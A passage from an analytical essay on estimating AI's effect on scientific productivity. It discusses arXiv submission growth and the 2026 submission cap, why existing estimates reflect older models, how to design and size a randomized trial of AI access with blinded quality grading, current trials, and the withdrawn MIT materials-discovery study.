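Submissions to arXiv provide a rough check on these sums. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the totals for three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

If submissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received 63% more. Even if every author used AI and produced 25% more as a result, that would explain less than half of the excess by simple arithmetic. Many authors were also using AI by September 2024, so the starting figure already included some of its effect.

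Newer models may have raised output more than older ones did, but there are other explanations. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). We can learn little about such authors from an average gain. Interest in AI as a subject has also grown. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

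A submission also isn't necessarily a contribution to science. According to Gault, arXiv's staff see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles, and many submissions don't meet the archive's standards. The 63% is therefore a poor estimate of growth in useful research.

The choice of date can also distort counts of papers. In Peter Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a blog discussion of physics preprints, submissions in early 2026 were up about 13% from a year earlier when counted by original submission date. They seemed to have doubled when counted by the date of each paper's latest version, because that method moves older papers into recent months when they are revised.

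On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every 4.5 papers.

Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is one day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only 1%. It might have risen more without the limit, but there is no comparison group to show by how much. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that large collaborations can get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

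Avasthi objects that the limit makes the pace of the scientific record depend on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. Dietterich would presumably reply that the volume of submissions already delays good papers by days or weeks. Either way, AI has made papers easier to write without giving moderators more time to check them, so a forecast needs to deduct something for checking.

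The limit will also distort future field studies that count preprints. Suppose AI raises a prolific author's output from two papers a month to four. If the author submits them all personally, arXiv accepts two a month with or without AI, and the measured effect is zero.

### Why the estimates describe older models

Because of publication delays, even an article from mid-2025 may have been drafted in 2023, with models that scientists have since replaced. Kusumegi and colleagues write that the size of their effect "reflects a particular generation of models over a particular window of time".

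The kind of help AI gives scientists has also changed. In 2023, chatbots mostly gave scientists text. By mid-2026, scientists were using OpenAI's Codex to write code and analyse results. Among the heaviest users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for work that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% among other researchers. Newer tools could therefore raise output by more than the field estimates suggest. They could also affect soundness more directly, because AI can make mistakes in the analyses it runs.

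Extending the matched study's 19%, 42% and 72% into 2026 as a measure of improving models would be a mistake, because more scientists were adopting AI each year and the labelling rule may have added a growing bias. A forecaster would do better to start with the whole range from 7% to 72%, apply it to users' share of output, deduct for displacement and refereeing, and then allow for a larger effect from newer models. Forecasters can use benchmarks to identify which tasks have recently become possible, and field studies to estimate how long such changes take to reach publication.

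### A design that could measure quality

A better study would start by assigning access to AI, most simply by lottery, instead of leaving the choice to scientists. OpenAI planned to give 10,000 researchers free access in summer 2026 and to reach 100,000 through 2027, and it asks them to apply. If more eligible people apply than it can admit at once, it could draw lots for the order of admission and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The draw should be between research groups, because each successful applicant may invite four collaborators and could otherwise bring in people from the waiting list.

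A university system could instead buy licences for one campus at a time, in random order. The random order would make parallel trends hold on average, and researchers could use estimators for staggered adoption to compare licensed campuses with those still waiting.

Scientists without a licence can still use other AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely and recommends an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who was offered access with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used AI. If 80% of those offered access and 30% of the others use AI, the estimate is half of AI's effect on a user, just as estimates shrink when a detector mislabels people. Dividing the estimate by the difference in use, 0.5, gives the effect on people who used AI because of the offer.

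With participants' consent, researchers could use logs of the participants' AI use to explain the results. But they shouldn't regroup participants by how much they used AI, because heavy users may differ from light users in other ways.

The researchers should also publish their outcomes and scoring guide before anyone gets access. If they test 12 unrelated measures of quality at the 5% level and AI affects none of them, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

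Experts would then grade the papers without knowing which group they came from, giving separate scores for soundness and importance. Even with the authors' names hidden, graders may recognise chatbot prose or give good English too much credit, so an editor could rewrite every paper in the same plain format, covering the question, data, method, results and limitations, and ask the authors to confirm that their claims had not changed. The graders should also get the data and code, because they can't find a programming error from a summary. Other readers could score clarity from the original text.

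Finally, the study has to include projects that scientists don't publish. Participants would list all their current projects at the start, and graders would later score each one, including unfinished drafts. In the earlier example of a scientist with four projects, the average quality of published papers fell even though every project improved. Scoring all four projects gives an average of 55 without AI and 57 with it, the correct two-point gain. Projects that begin after the lottery need a separate analysis because AI may affect what people choose to work on.

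### How many papers it would take

The necessary sample depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level,

Papers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For d = 0.1, this gives about 1,570 papers per group, or 3,140 in total. If two experts each spent four hours on every paper, grading would take about 25,000 hours, or 14 years of one person's full-time work. That is expensive but feasible for a national funder, since the UK's 2021 assessment had at least two specialists rate each of tens of thousands of articles.

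The 1,570 assumes one paper per author, perfectly reliable grades and a comparison group that doesn't use AI. Without these assumptions, the number rises quickly:

| Complication | Papers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 1,570 |
| Three papers per author, with a correlation of 0.4 between their scores | 2,826 |
| Half the variation in grades is noise | 3,140 |
| The offer raises AI use by only 50 percentage points | 6,280 |

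Papers by the same author tend to be of similar quality, so a second paper adds less information than a paper by someone else. With m papers per author and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the number of papers has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For three papers and a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 1.8. The study would need more papers but fewer authors, with about 942 authors per group.

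Randomising campuses would require even more papers. If each campus supplied 100 papers and the correlation between papers from the same campus was only 0.02, the study would need about 4,700 papers from 47 campuses in each group.

The AI help also has to be substantial. Wang and colleagues had about 15,500 preprints in each group, nearly ten times the basic requirement, but their feedback led to only 0.005 extra revisions per paper in the following month, or one for every 200 papers. Even if each extra revision improved a paper by a full standard deviation, average quality would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that by grading papers would take about 628,000 per group.

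### Trials that come close

Lyttelton and Wilmers, of MIT, are running a trial that has several of these features. They offer half of the participating social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, a coding agent, and survey everyone again after three and six months. Participants submit a recent empirical paper, and the researchers record its length, target journal and number of results. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic fund the trial.

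Anthropic describes what appears to be the same study. Its first survey included 1,260 quantitative social scientists, and the results of the experiment are still to come. If all of them took part and supplied one paper each, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. But the number of results in a paper doesn't show whether they are right, and six months is too short for most projects to reach a journal. The researchers have also promised not to share the papers, so outside experts could not grade them without new consent.

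A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, follows early-career economists for 24 months. It aims to recruit 504 people and offer half of them an AI tool that gives detailed feedback on papers. The outcomes include desk rejections and invitations to revise, which are decided by editors outside the trial. With 252 people per group, the trial has only about a 20% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The comparison group also gets the tool after 12 months, which leaves little time for journals to reach decisions before both groups have it.

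The same trial includes a direct quality score, but the AI tool itself produces it. People who have followed the tool's advice for a year may score well because they have learned what raises the score. The registration describes the score as a measure of "algorithmic compliance", not of ultimate scientific validity.

Smaller experiments have better grading but less realistic work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, Huang, Long and Pi (2025) planned to have 400 students write research proposals in up to two hours. Some groups would be banned from using AI, with screen recordings to enforce the ban. Human graders would score the proposals anonymously. This should show whether AI helps someone write a convincing plan, but not whether the research would succeed.

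In *Harnessing GPT for enhanced academic writing*, Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025) had experts rate manuscripts for originality, methodological rigour and other qualities before and after a three-day event. Only 22 researchers took part. A trial with 11 people per group and one score per person can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, enough to move a typical paper to the 88th percentile. Using the scores from before the event makes smaller differences detectable, but probably not ones as small as a realistic effect.

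### The disowned study of materials discovery

Even a well-designed study is useless if its data aren't real. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a random rollout of an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* lists the reported gains as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. As described, the study had two features that field comparisons lack, random assignment of the AI tool and outcomes beyond publication counts.

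In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn (MIT, *Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists named in the paper's acknowledgments, said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Forecasters should give its figures no weight, even as the top of a range.

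Checking the paper's statistical methods could not have shown whether the data were real. Publishing a plan in advance wouldn't show this either, because someone who invents data can make it fit the plan. An independent body could hold the lottery list, the usage logs and the original manuscripts, and confirm with the employer or university that the trial took place. Other researchers could then rerun the analysis from those records rather than from a file the study's author supplied.
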